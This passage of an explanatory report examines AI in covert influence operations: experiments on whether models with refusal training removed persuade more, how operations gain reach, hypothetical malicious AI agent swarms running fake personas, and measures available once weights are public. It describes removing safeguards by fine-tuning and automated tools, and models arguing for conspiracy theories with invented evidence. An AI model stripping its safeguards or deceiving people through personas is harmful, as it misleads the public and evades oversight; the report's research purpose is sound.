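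The evidence about CopyCop is biased in the opposite direction. Recorded Future could examine its models because their notes appeared in published articles and because Dougan likes to talk about his work. A more discreet network with a better model would leave neither kind of evidence. Known uses of uncensored models will therefore tend to look clumsier than typical ones, which is another reason to be cautious about the claim that altering a model causes mistakes.

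Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its investigators catch people, and some accounts connected to the Tech and Tariffs campaign had spread false claims that OpenAI had lost users' data. Neither fact makes its findings wrong. Outsiders can check many of the posts and websites it names, but not how many other cases it found, how often ChatGPT complied with a harmful request, or how many suspicious accounts it decided were innocent.

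Companies can fill some of the gaps in what each of them sees by cooperating. OpenAI began investigating No Bell after a tip from Meta, which could see the fake Facebook pages but not the requests behind the articles. When an operation runs its own model, the social media company may be the only one with any evidence. It can see who posts, when, and which accounts act together, but it can seldom tell from a well-written comment which model wrote it or whether that model would once have refused the request.

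## Whether a model without safeguards persuades people better

In the most direct comparison so far, GPT-4o changed people's beliefs about as much with its safeguards as without them. An operator who switches to an altered model gains privacy and meets fewer refusals, but does not necessarily get better arguments. There is strong evidence that AI can persuade people, but much less that removing its safeguards makes it more persuasive, or that experiments with paid participants in long chats can predict the effect of posts people see in passing.

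### From GPT-3's articles to conversations

For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. They took six articles from covert campaigns that were probably Iranian or Russian and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the original article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. Each respondent read articles on two topics and rated the main claims for all six topics, so the four unread topics served as a comparison.

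Of respondents who had not read an article, 24.4% agreed with its main claim. Agreement was 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4% among those who read the real propaganda. It rose to 52.7% for GPT-3's version when a person improved the instructions and chose the best of three articles on each topic. This GPT-3 had no refusal training to remove, so the experiment shows that a model without safeguards can persuade people, but not that lacking safeguards makes it more persuasive. Respondents answered right after reading a single article. Many had probably never heard the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall, and may have agreed only because they had read it in the article.

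Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that chats with four models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. A chat takes longer than a video, so the format may explain part of the difference.

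### GPT-4o with and without its safeguards

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Two of the experiments show how safeguards affect persuasion. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory, with permission to invent evidence, and participants rated their belief again. Some spoke to a version that FAR.AI had fine-tuned to stop refusing, and others to the standard version.

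| | Safeguards removed | Standard GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 |
| Tried to promote the theory when told to | 97% | 97% |
| Change in belief when arguing for it | +13.6 points | +11.9 points |
| Change in belief when arguing against it | −12.1 points | −12.9 points |
| False claims when arguing for it | 26.5% | 22.8% |
| False claims when arguing against it | 11.8% | 4.5% |

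The altered version outperformed the standard version at promoting conspiracy theories by about 1.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 3.9. The data are therefore consistent with no advantage, but also with one of nearly four points, a third of the standard version's effect. Costello and colleagues recruited the two groups separately, so small differences between the groups could also have affected the result.

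The gap is so small because refusal training reduces persuasion mainly by stopping a model from trying, and standard GPT-4o tried just as often as the altered version. Both versions also made between 12 and 13 concrete, checkable claims per conversation, although the altered version wrote about a third fewer words.

Removing the safeguards made GPT-4o less accurate, most noticeably when it argued against a conspiracy theory. Arditi and colleagues saw a similar small loss of truthfulness after erasing the refusal direction, though FAR.AI used a different method. Lower accuracy would matter to an operator who wants journalists to believe them, but it seemed to bother the participants very little. They rated the arguments for a theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it, perhaps because they had chosen theories they already partly believed.

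Arguments against a theory were more likely than arguments for it to produce a very large change, an advantage for the truth that the averages don't show. With the altered model, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

### What happens when a model does refuse

Costello and colleagues then gave the same task to four newer models with their standard safeguards, in an experiment with 1,272 people.

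| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it had instructions to promote it, and declined outright in another 15.6%. People whom the researchers had assigned to hear a case for a conspiracy theory came away believing it less. Suppose that a model complies in a share *a* of conversations, changes belief by C points when it does and by N points when it does not. Its average effect is then

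$$E = a\,C + (1-a)\,N$$

Removing safeguards raises *a* towards 1. For GPT-4o, *a* was already 0.97, so removing them could gain almost nothing. For GPT-5.2, *a* was 0.21 and N was probably well below zero. If GPT-5.2 without safeguards were as persuasive as the other three models, removing its safeguards would change the result by 30 to 37 points.

Costello and colleagues did not test such a version or try to jailbreak GPT-5.2. An operator would have little reason to do either, since Claude, Gemini and Grok performed the task without alteration. GPT-5.2's behaviour may also be specific to well-known falsehoods. Its predecessor GPT-5.1 still argued for most conspiracy theories in FAR.AI's tests, and there is even less reason for a model to refuse to argue for a partisan opinion.

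### The instruction to be accurate

In another experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues used standard GPT-4o but withdrew its permission to invent evidence and told it to use only "accurate and truthful arguments". The share of false claims in arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the average increase in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Arguments against the theories reduced belief by 11 points, about as much as before.

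Part of the drop came from conversations in which GPT-4o failed to promote the theory. Compliance fell to 85.2%, and in the remaining 14.8% belief went down by 14.4 points, often because the model began listing facts and ended up arguing the other side. The formula for the average effect then gives the change in belief when the model did comply:

$$C=\frac{4.55+0.148\times 14.4}{0.852}\approx 7.8$$

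Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the rise in non-compliance, but by this estimate weaker arguments account for about four points and non-compliance for about three. The split is approximate because the theories GPT-4o would not promote may also have been the hardest to defend. Costello and colleagues did not preregister this experiment separately, and they call its results exploratory.

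GPT-4o could still mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A rule requiring accuracy would therefore do little against the operators who linked to genuine news about electricity prices. Anyone running a downloaded model can also omit the rule.

Even a provider's instruction may fail if a user asks for the opposite. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, gave GPT-4o a standing instruction not to produce propaganda, then requested propaganda articles. Their detector classified 99% of the results as propaganda, based on features of the writing such as loaded language and appeals to fear. It did not measure effects on readers. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o mostly followed the accuracy rule, possibly because nobody asked it to break the rule.

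### What makes a conversation persuasive

Persuasive models tend to make many factual claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied 19 models in chats with 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. They gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Models told to appeal to the person's moral values did worse than those told only to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

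Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, but the claims also became less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

The false claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The accuracy instruction did make GPT-4o much less persuasive, but this may be because the subject was conspiracy theories. Political issues usually offer true facts for either side, whereas 91% of the conspiracy theories were false, and a model that may not invent evidence for them soon runs short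 of it. On ordinary political issues, removing a model's reluctance to lie would therefore do little to help an operator persuade people.

Chen and colleagues found that the same fact-heavy instructions lowered GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points but slightly increased that of other models.

A model's advantage also depends on how quickly and how much it writes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI models against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The models won by 4.6 points on average. When the researchers made a model write messages of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before each reply, as the debaters did, it only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. An operator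 posing as an ordinary person online has to accept similar limits, because a 300-word answer in under a second does not look human.

### A small open model trained to persuade

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough for a laptop, as persuasive as a frontier model. Fine-tuning Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no significant gain. A second method left the weights alone and used a reward model trained to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. The Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect:

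$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y_i} R(h, y_i)$$

Using a reward model to choose among possible replies, given the conversation so far, raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9. That is about the same as the 8.6 points of an older frontier model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The best model in the study, GPT-4o's March 2025 version, scored 11.8.

The Llama model also relied on a much larger model, because its reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations with paid participants. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". That is true of the Llama model and reward model together, but fine-tuning the Llama model's own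 weights did not make it that persuasive.

An operator could probably build a reward model from open weights, but would still need data on what changes people's minds. Likes and replies on social media are poor evidence of what people believe. Reward modeling also lowered the share of accurate claims made by the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning had raised that share by 4.9 points without making the models more persuasive.

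### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants from the study with the debaters again after five to ten months. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable level.

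The persuasive effect seems to fade more slowly as time passes. If it shrank to 40% of its size each month, only about 1% would remain after five months (0.4<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.01), but about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues. The fading suggests that an operator's conversations would affect a vote far more if they took place shortly beforehand than if they took place months earlier.

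Correcting the false claims soon after the conversation can undo the effect entirely. After the altered GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it might have used false information. A standard GPT-4o then read the whole conversation and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. In the experiment where standard GPT-4o had argued for the conspiracy theory, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level after the correction.

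These participants got a rebuttal from a model within minutes, tailored to exactly what they had heard. People who meet a fake persona online rarely get anything like that. So although the experiments show that the new beliefs were not hard to change, they give no reason to expect a fact-check published weeks later to work as well.

### Posts and petitions

An influence operation spreads further if the people it convinces pass the message on, but they may be reluctant to. In the experiment with four newer models, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation and to say how likely they would be to share it, but nobody posted anything.

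When the models argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for one, that share rose by only 8.8 and 8.5 points respectively, and neither increase was statistically significant. Gemini produced no clear change. Yet all three models had raised belief substantially. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation.

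AI can get people to act, even if they are reluctant to post. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models urged British participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Signing required a name and an email address. Chats raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

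Different strategies worked best for changing opinions and for gaining signatures. Of the eight tested, supplying facts on the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for getting people to sign. The models also gained most of the extra signatures from people who already sympathised with the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who did not. Much of the contrast with the posting experiment is probably because signing a respectable petition carries less social risk than promoting a conspiracy theory. An operation that wants to mobilise existing supporters, as the Internet Research Agency did with its rallies in Houston, may therefore get more from AI than that experiment suggests.

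### From paid chats to posts in passing

The participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss a subject with a chatbot, usually for several minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when persuasion has to fit into ordinary use. They built a chatbot service that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and let people use it for four weeks before the test began. They then divided 3,160 users at random into three groups:

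- One group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.
- Another group had an unmodified chatbot.
- The last group also had an unmodified chatbot, but ended with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In an imaginary referendum on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by about one percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

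Many users never met the hidden arguments. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it at all, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. To estimate the effect on users who did receive an argument, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by 0.51, the increase in the share of people who received one:

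$$\frac{0.034}{0.51}\approx 0.07$$

This is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so the rarity of the hidden arguments explains just part of the difference. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation against 212 in the open chat, and they interrupted discussions of other topics. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to argue had over twice as many conversations in which it tried to persuade them, but they were no more persuaded.

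The experiment is better evidence about AI companies that might manipulate their own users than about fake accounts. A fake account on X can raise any subject without waiting for an opening, but its posts come from a stranger. The users in the experiment had come to know the chatbot, and Velez and colleagues had paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week. The researchers also did not need to alter the models for the task. In a separate test where the models openly tried to change people's views on basic income, Claude moved opinion by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek, the open-weight model, by 0.56, though the gap could be due to chance.

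The evidence on short texts comes from surveys, where people have to read what the researchers show them. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation. A social media comment is much shorter. If it made two factual claims, and each added 0.3 points as in the conversations, it would move a reader by roughly half a point before the effect began to fade. This estimate extrapolates from long chats well beyond the data. It also ignores repetition, and fifty comments that seem to come from fifty people may affect a reader differently from one.

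None of these experiments compared posts from altered and standard models in a real social media feed. An altered model could be more persuasive there if the standard one would refuse the task or tone the message down. There is little reason to expect a difference for the partisan comments that standard models already write on request.

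## Whether cheap content turns into reach

Most influence operations caught using AI have had small audiences, and those that did better usually reached people through popular accounts, influencers or real news outlets. Michigan Public (2024) quoted Ben Nimmo of OpenAI as saying that AI gives operators more text and better translations but does not solve their main problem, distribution. *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (Dark Reading, 2024) reported that none of the five operations OpenAI had just exposed scored above 2 on the six-step Breakout Scale. A few later operations have scored 4 or 5.

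### Six tweets from one prompt

A user in the Russian operation Fish Food had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers and had over 150,000 views, while the least-viewed was posted by an account with 827 followers and had 57. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI.

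The comparison is useful because the same model wrote all six tweets for the same user at the same time. The larger account had about 600,000 followers, roughly 730 times as many as the smaller one, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. An operator with only the small account would need about 2,600 such tweets to get as many views, mostly from the same few people. AI would make those tweets cheap to write, but the operator would still lack the larger account's followers.

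But this was not a controlled experiment. The operators may have given the best tweet to the most popular account, and OpenAI published follower counts only for the accounts at the two extremes. All six tweets were AI-written and probably similar in quality, so they cannot show how far a much better tweet would have spread from the small account, or whether a human writer would have done better.

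Follower counts do not fully explain how many views a video gets. The TikTok channel of Stop News, another Russian operation, had about 1,900 followers, yet OpenAI recorded 63,300 views for its most popular video and 87 for its least popular. Because all the videos came from one channel, their subject, their timing or TikTok's recommendations must account for most of that difference. Cheap production can help on a platform like this, since each extra video is another chance of a hit. But OpenAI saw no evidence that the videos had spread further or that the media had cited them. On X, the operation's main account had 172 followers and never got more than four retweets for a post.

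Follower counts can also be misleading. In an operation called Vague Focus, one X account had 17,000 followers, but its owner had opened it in 2014 under another name and used it for three days. It then stayed silent until mid-2024. OpenAI considers this typical of hijacked and repurposed accounts. Their followers may not be interested in the new posts, or may no longer use X.

### Fifty thousand posts from one Chinese unit

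The ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement reported that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of these, or under 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments. The rate of genuine engagement may be even lower, because the operators reported these figures themselves and had reasons to exaggerate, and some of the shares and comments could have come from the programme's own fake accounts.

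Cheap content can be useful even when its success rate is low. If 0.3% of posts succeed, an operator needs about 333 posts for each success. At Musser's estimate of 44 cents for a human-written post, each success would cost about $147. If AI drafts cost 10 cents each to produce and check, and 80% of them are usable, each success would cost about $42. The operator could then get over three times as many successes with the same budget.

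That calculation holds only if more posts bring proportionally more successes. If nearly all the 150 successes came from a few popular accounts, thousands of extra posts from unpopular accounts would add almost no successes. The user's report does not establish where the successes came from or how many of the posts AI wrote, so the 0.3% is weak evidence of AI's effect.

The unit's campaign against Sanae Takaichi did worse. Its most popular YouTube video had four views at the end of November 2025. Its most viewed cartoon on Pixiv had 108 views, and most of its tweets got no reaction. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

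AI did not bring engagement to a Russian-linked bot campaign in August 2025. Axios' *AI-powered disinformation targets Ukraine* (2025) reports that the analytics company PeakMetrics found signs of generative AI in the posts. The campaign otherwise resembled those without AI, including in how few people responded, and Molly Dwyer of PeakMetrics said she was surprised that so little about it was unexpected.

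Harassment is different because it needs only one reader, so view counts are a poor measure of fifty insulting replies to one person. The Chinese user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up entirely after sustained abuse. OpenAI could not confirm this, and three of the main targets still had active accounts in late November 2025.

### Audiences borrowed from news outlets and influencers

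The Iranian operation Bogus Bylines, which used ChatGPT for both articles and social media comments, provides the clearest comparison of distribution methods. The comments attracted few likes, views or replies, and OpenAI put them in Category 2. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 because real outlets published them. According to Antoniuk, the operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers.

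Those two million followers are a potential audience, but no public figures show how many people read the articles. Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. Some were also easy to place. NPR reports that one of the invented journalists posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts beforehand. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors.

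The Iranian case also suggests that the quality of content can affect its distribution. Editors decide what to publish partly by reading the text, so if AI made these articles sound more authentic, as the researcher Darren Linvill believes, it helped the operators get them published. Editors were not always demanding, though, since a Ghanaian website published the garbled No Bell article.

The operation with the highest rating, Dark Clark, earned it with very little text. It was the first operation OpenAI rated Category 5. Its Russian operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima in May 2026, posing as the regional education authority and telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera is a hero to some Ukrainian nationalists, but many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event, and Polish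 media picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

Dark Clark also spread a fake audio clip during protests in Bolivia. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial, which shows that the claim had spread far enough to worry officials, but not how many people believed it.

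CopyCop, the Russian network that runs altered Llama models, reaches its audience mainly through influencers. Recorded Future found that its stories regularly get high engagement from real users on several platforms and have sometimes entered mainstream political debate. But only six of its 35 new sites for American readers had published an original story or received a mention on social media. The altered models thus mostly produce rewritten news that few people share, rather than the fabricated stories that spread.

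### What the Breakout ratings can show

OpenAI has published ratings for many of these operations, including a Category 1 rating in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026).

| Operation | Main route to an audience | Signs of reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs | Fake accounts on X | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
| Vague Focus | Accounts on several platforms | Little evidence that real people shared its posts | Low 2 |
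| Bogus Bylines, comments | Social media | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |
| Fish Food | Established X and Telegram accounts | A linked Telegram channel with 1.4 million subscribers | High 3 |
| Trolling Stone | Facebook pages and Argentine news sites | A few hundred followers for a typical page | Low 4 |
| No Bell | Facebook pages and African news sites | 53 articles under one invented name | Low 4 |
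| Bogus Bylines, articles | Small and medium-sized outlets | Nearly 100 articles | 4 |
| Dark Clark | Forgeries picked up by news media | Official denials and a politician's response | 5 |

OpenAI says that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that get material into real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. The ratings are weak evidence for this because they partly depend on media pickup. The scale puts an operation in Category 4 once mainstream media pick up its material, however few people read it.

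The ratings show that using AI did not determine how far an operation spread. All the operations in the table used ChatGPT for some of their work, yet their ratings range from Category 1 to Category 5. The Iranian operators got different ratings for two ways of distributing ChatGPT's text.

### What changed when DC Weekly adopted AI

Few studies compare the same operation before and after it began using AI. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, made that comparison for DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Until September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word from other outlets, mainly the far-right site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then began using AI to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers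 could date the change because one article included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site began using AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. They left out the two slow months just before the change because including them would have exaggerated the increase. They acknowledge that something else at the site could have changed at the same time.

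The subjects changed too. The researchers used software to estimate what share of each article, p<sub>i</sub>, belonged to each of 28 topics, and then calculated the article's entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{28}p_i\log p_i$$

Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the article mixes more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which Wack and colleagues call almost a doubling, though it is an increase of about 55%. They interpret the rise as greater variety across the site, but the average measures how mixed each article is. A site with 28 articles, each on a different single topic, would score zero despite its variety. A separate test provides better evidence that coverage changed, because it found that the site gave more attention to crime, guns and international news after it adopted AI.

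To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten after. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

DC Weekly therefore produced more without a detectable loss of quality, but the study did not measure how many people read it. If n is the number of articles, r the average number of readers per article and e the average effect on a reader, then

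$$\text{total effect}=n\times r\times e$$

AI multiplied the number of articles by 2.4 and left the effect on each reader about the same. If the number of readers per article also stayed the same, the total effect would have grown to 2.4 times its old value. If the same readers had spread their attention over more articles, readers per article would have fallen to about 42% of the old value (1 ÷ 2.4) and the total effect would not have changed.

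The site's greatest known success came from a single false story rather than from volume. It helped spread the claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated the claim, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues think most of the site's articles served mainly to make it look like a real newspaper, so AI may have helped such stories spread by making their source more believable. Readership figures for the ordinary articles would not capture this effect.

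### Could AI personas build an audience of their own?

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that AI could remove the distribution problem as well as make text cheaper to produce. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue a common goal across platforms. The agents vary what they write, adapt to people's responses and need little human supervision.

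Schroeder and colleagues start from the limits of human labour. Research on the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to its content, and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues point out that human staff are expensive and slow to learn from their mistakes, though they don't attribute the result entirely to technical weaknesses.

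A swarm of agents could instead map a social network, find a suitable community and join it as apparently ordinary members. They could take part for months, gain followers and test which messages spread best. If enough of them seemed to agree, real members might mistake their opinion for the majority view and start repeating it. The operator would then have an audience without buying popular accounts or persuading editors.

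Repetition might also help. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the illusory truth effect, in which people become more likely to believe a claim after seeing it repeatedly. Campaigns have long exploited this by posting identical messages from many accounts, but these are easy to detect. AI can reword each message, and a swarm could also vary when its accounts post.

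The plan depends on learning from the audience's reactions, which is difficult for accounts with hardly any audience. Suppose that an operator wants to know whether a new style of post raises the success rate from p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>2</sub>. A common rule of thumb for the number of posts needed in each style is

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. Detecting an improvement from 0.3% to 0.45% would take about 27,000 posts in each style, so the test would use up roughly the Chinese unit's entire reported output. A swarm could learn faster from views or likes, which are more common than 300 shares, but many of the accounts in OpenAI's cases got almost none of those either. Operators who already have an audience would find such testing much easier.

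The agents' accounts also have to stay online. If a platform removed 5% of them each week, for example, about 7% would be left after a year (0.95<sup>52</sup> ≈ 0.07). Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional on how platforms recommend and moderate content. They also note that people may respond to a flood of AI posts by moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets.

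A swarm could do some damage without building an audience, for instance by harassing a journalist. It could also fill websites with false claims in the hope that AI companies will use them as training data. Schroeder and colleagues think the pro-Kremlin Pravda network is already trying this, because it duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. If chatbots repeated the claims, an operation could reach people without popular accounts, and the volume of text would matter much more than it does on X.

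### What happened in 2026

AI agents can now do much of the work a swarm requires. *The robots are trying to destroy democracy, but first, a typo* (endhitz) cites a University of Southern California study in which agents coordinated propaganda without human direction. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the warning to Africa. It is still unclear whether such agents can win human followers.

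The public evidence so far suggests that influence operators find it hard to turn AI-generated content into reach. The agent campaigns that the *New York Times* reported were crude, and the Israeli firm IntelEye said its agents did little to raise engagement, though it had reason to play down its influence. Two Six Technologies' count of Russian and Chinese fake accounts on X shows no surge.

Some operators are moving towards automation, including the Chinese group behind the Data Center Bandwagon campaign, which wanted code to automate its logins. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) says the group also used fake personas posing as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the US. Like CopyCop, this tactic relies on an audience someone else has built, and it would need only a few convincing personas. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread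 meaningfully beyond its own activity.

None of this rules out a successful swarm, since the most convincing personas would be the hardest to detect. An operation might also spend a year gaining trust before it tried to influence anyone, in which case low engagement in 2026 would be weak evidence about 2027. The swarm argument would have stronger support if a group of accounts started with no followers, attracted thousands of real ones and later turned out to be AI agents. No publicly documented case clearly fits that description.

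A month after the US midterm elections of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a thorough assessment of how many voters covert AI accounts reached. Such work can take years, and the study of who saw the Internet Research Agency's tweets in 2016 did not appear until 2023. The cases OpenAI exposed before the vote give only a partial picture. The two Chinese campaigns about American technology policy found almost no audience. Bogus Bylines had more success placing articles, but its articles were mainly about the war between the US and Iran, with American politics a secondary subject.

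## What can still be limited once weights are public

A developer who has published a model's weights can no longer decide who uses it. But an influence operator who runs that model privately still needs accounts on someone else's platform, and readers who take those accounts for real people. Platforms, journalists and ordinary users can interfere with both, whichever model wrote the posts. Rules for the model itself must take effect before release, or depend on hosting sites and on operators who choose to obey. Hardly anyone has measured how well any of these approaches work against influence operations.

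### Before the weights go out

People who think downloadable models make hosted safeguards optional care most about the decision to publish, since nobody can reverse it. According to NPR, Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers first evaluate a model's potential for harm. One way is a tamper test, in which testers remove the model's refusals and then see what it can do. The result of the first step has become predictable, since all 21 models in *TamperBench* failed to resist tampering. The second step is more informative, provided testers compare the altered model with models that are already public. They would probably find little difference for short partisan posts, which small open-weight models write without any alteration. They might find a difference if the model is unusually good at running accounts by itself or at persuading people over long conversations.

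A developer can withhold the weights, or release them in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, proposes sharing more capable models under certain conditions and restricting access when misuse is a credible threat. For instance, a developer could give the weights only to universities that agree to keep them secure.

An operator can ignore all this as long as one adequate model is public. Suppose five developers can build such a model and each has a 90% chance of holding it back. If they decide independently, the chance that all five do so is 59% (0.9<sup>5</sup>). In reality, Moonshot and DeepSeek already publish strong models. Masnick (2026) notes on the news site Techdirt that Anthropic has so far refused to release any open weights. This did not hinder the agent campaigns in the *New York Times* report, which ran on Chinese models. There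 is also no evidence that GPT-2's staged release prevented an influence operation.

### Sites that host altered models

Most people who want an uncensored model get it from a website, which can remove the listing or make users apply for access. According to NPR, Bengio and colleagues write that hosts such as Hugging Face can limit access to models trained specifically for "harmful purposes". That wording fits a model built to write scam messages, but it may not cover a general model with its refusals removed, which police and security researchers may also want.

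People download altered models, and the tools for making them, from Hugging Face and GitHub. Both are ordinary companies with terms of service, so a government or a public campaign could press them to change their rules. Andy Ogles, one of the members of the US House of Representatives who saw altered models at a demonstration in April 2026, said that such software was available on "kind of the black market", but NPR points out that the two sites are not a black market.

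A takedown doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. An operator can also start from the original model, which stays online, and remove the refusals in a few minutes with automated software. The developer of one such program told NPR that he is working to keep it available if the hosting sites take altered models down. A takedown rule would therefore mainly affect people who look for a ready-made model and give up when they can't find one. A small firm running fake personas might be among them, but a military intelligence service would not.

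People who want fewer open releases also favor this measure, but if their own argument from substitution is right, it will achieve little. Listings of such models have grown tenfold since 2024, which suggests that Hugging Face has not tried to remove them on a large scale, so its effect can't yet be judged from such a takedown.

### Finding fake accounts by what they do

A platform can look for accounts that opened on the same day, post the same links in the same order and mostly reply to one another. These patterns remain visible even when the posts are well written. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia recommend that platforms look for coordination before content, study behaviour instead of linguistic clues, and act against whole networks instead of single posts. They also suggest slowing down mass engagement, ranking suspicious material lower and asking for stronger proof of identity where the risk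 is high. The aim is to make each effective contact with a reader more expensive for the operation.

Musser's figures give a sense of how expensive it would have to be. At 44 cents for a human-written post and 12.5 cents for a usable AI one, AI saves 31.5 cents. If a working account costs A dollars and the platform removes it after n posts, accounts add A/n to the cost of each post. This cancels the saving when

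$$n=\frac{A}{0.315}$$

At $5 per working account, that is about 16 posts. The price is only an illustration, but a working account can cost much more than its list price. Maor Sellek said only one in ten of the accounts IntelEye bought worked. At that rate, accounts sold for 50 cents each would cost $5 per working account.

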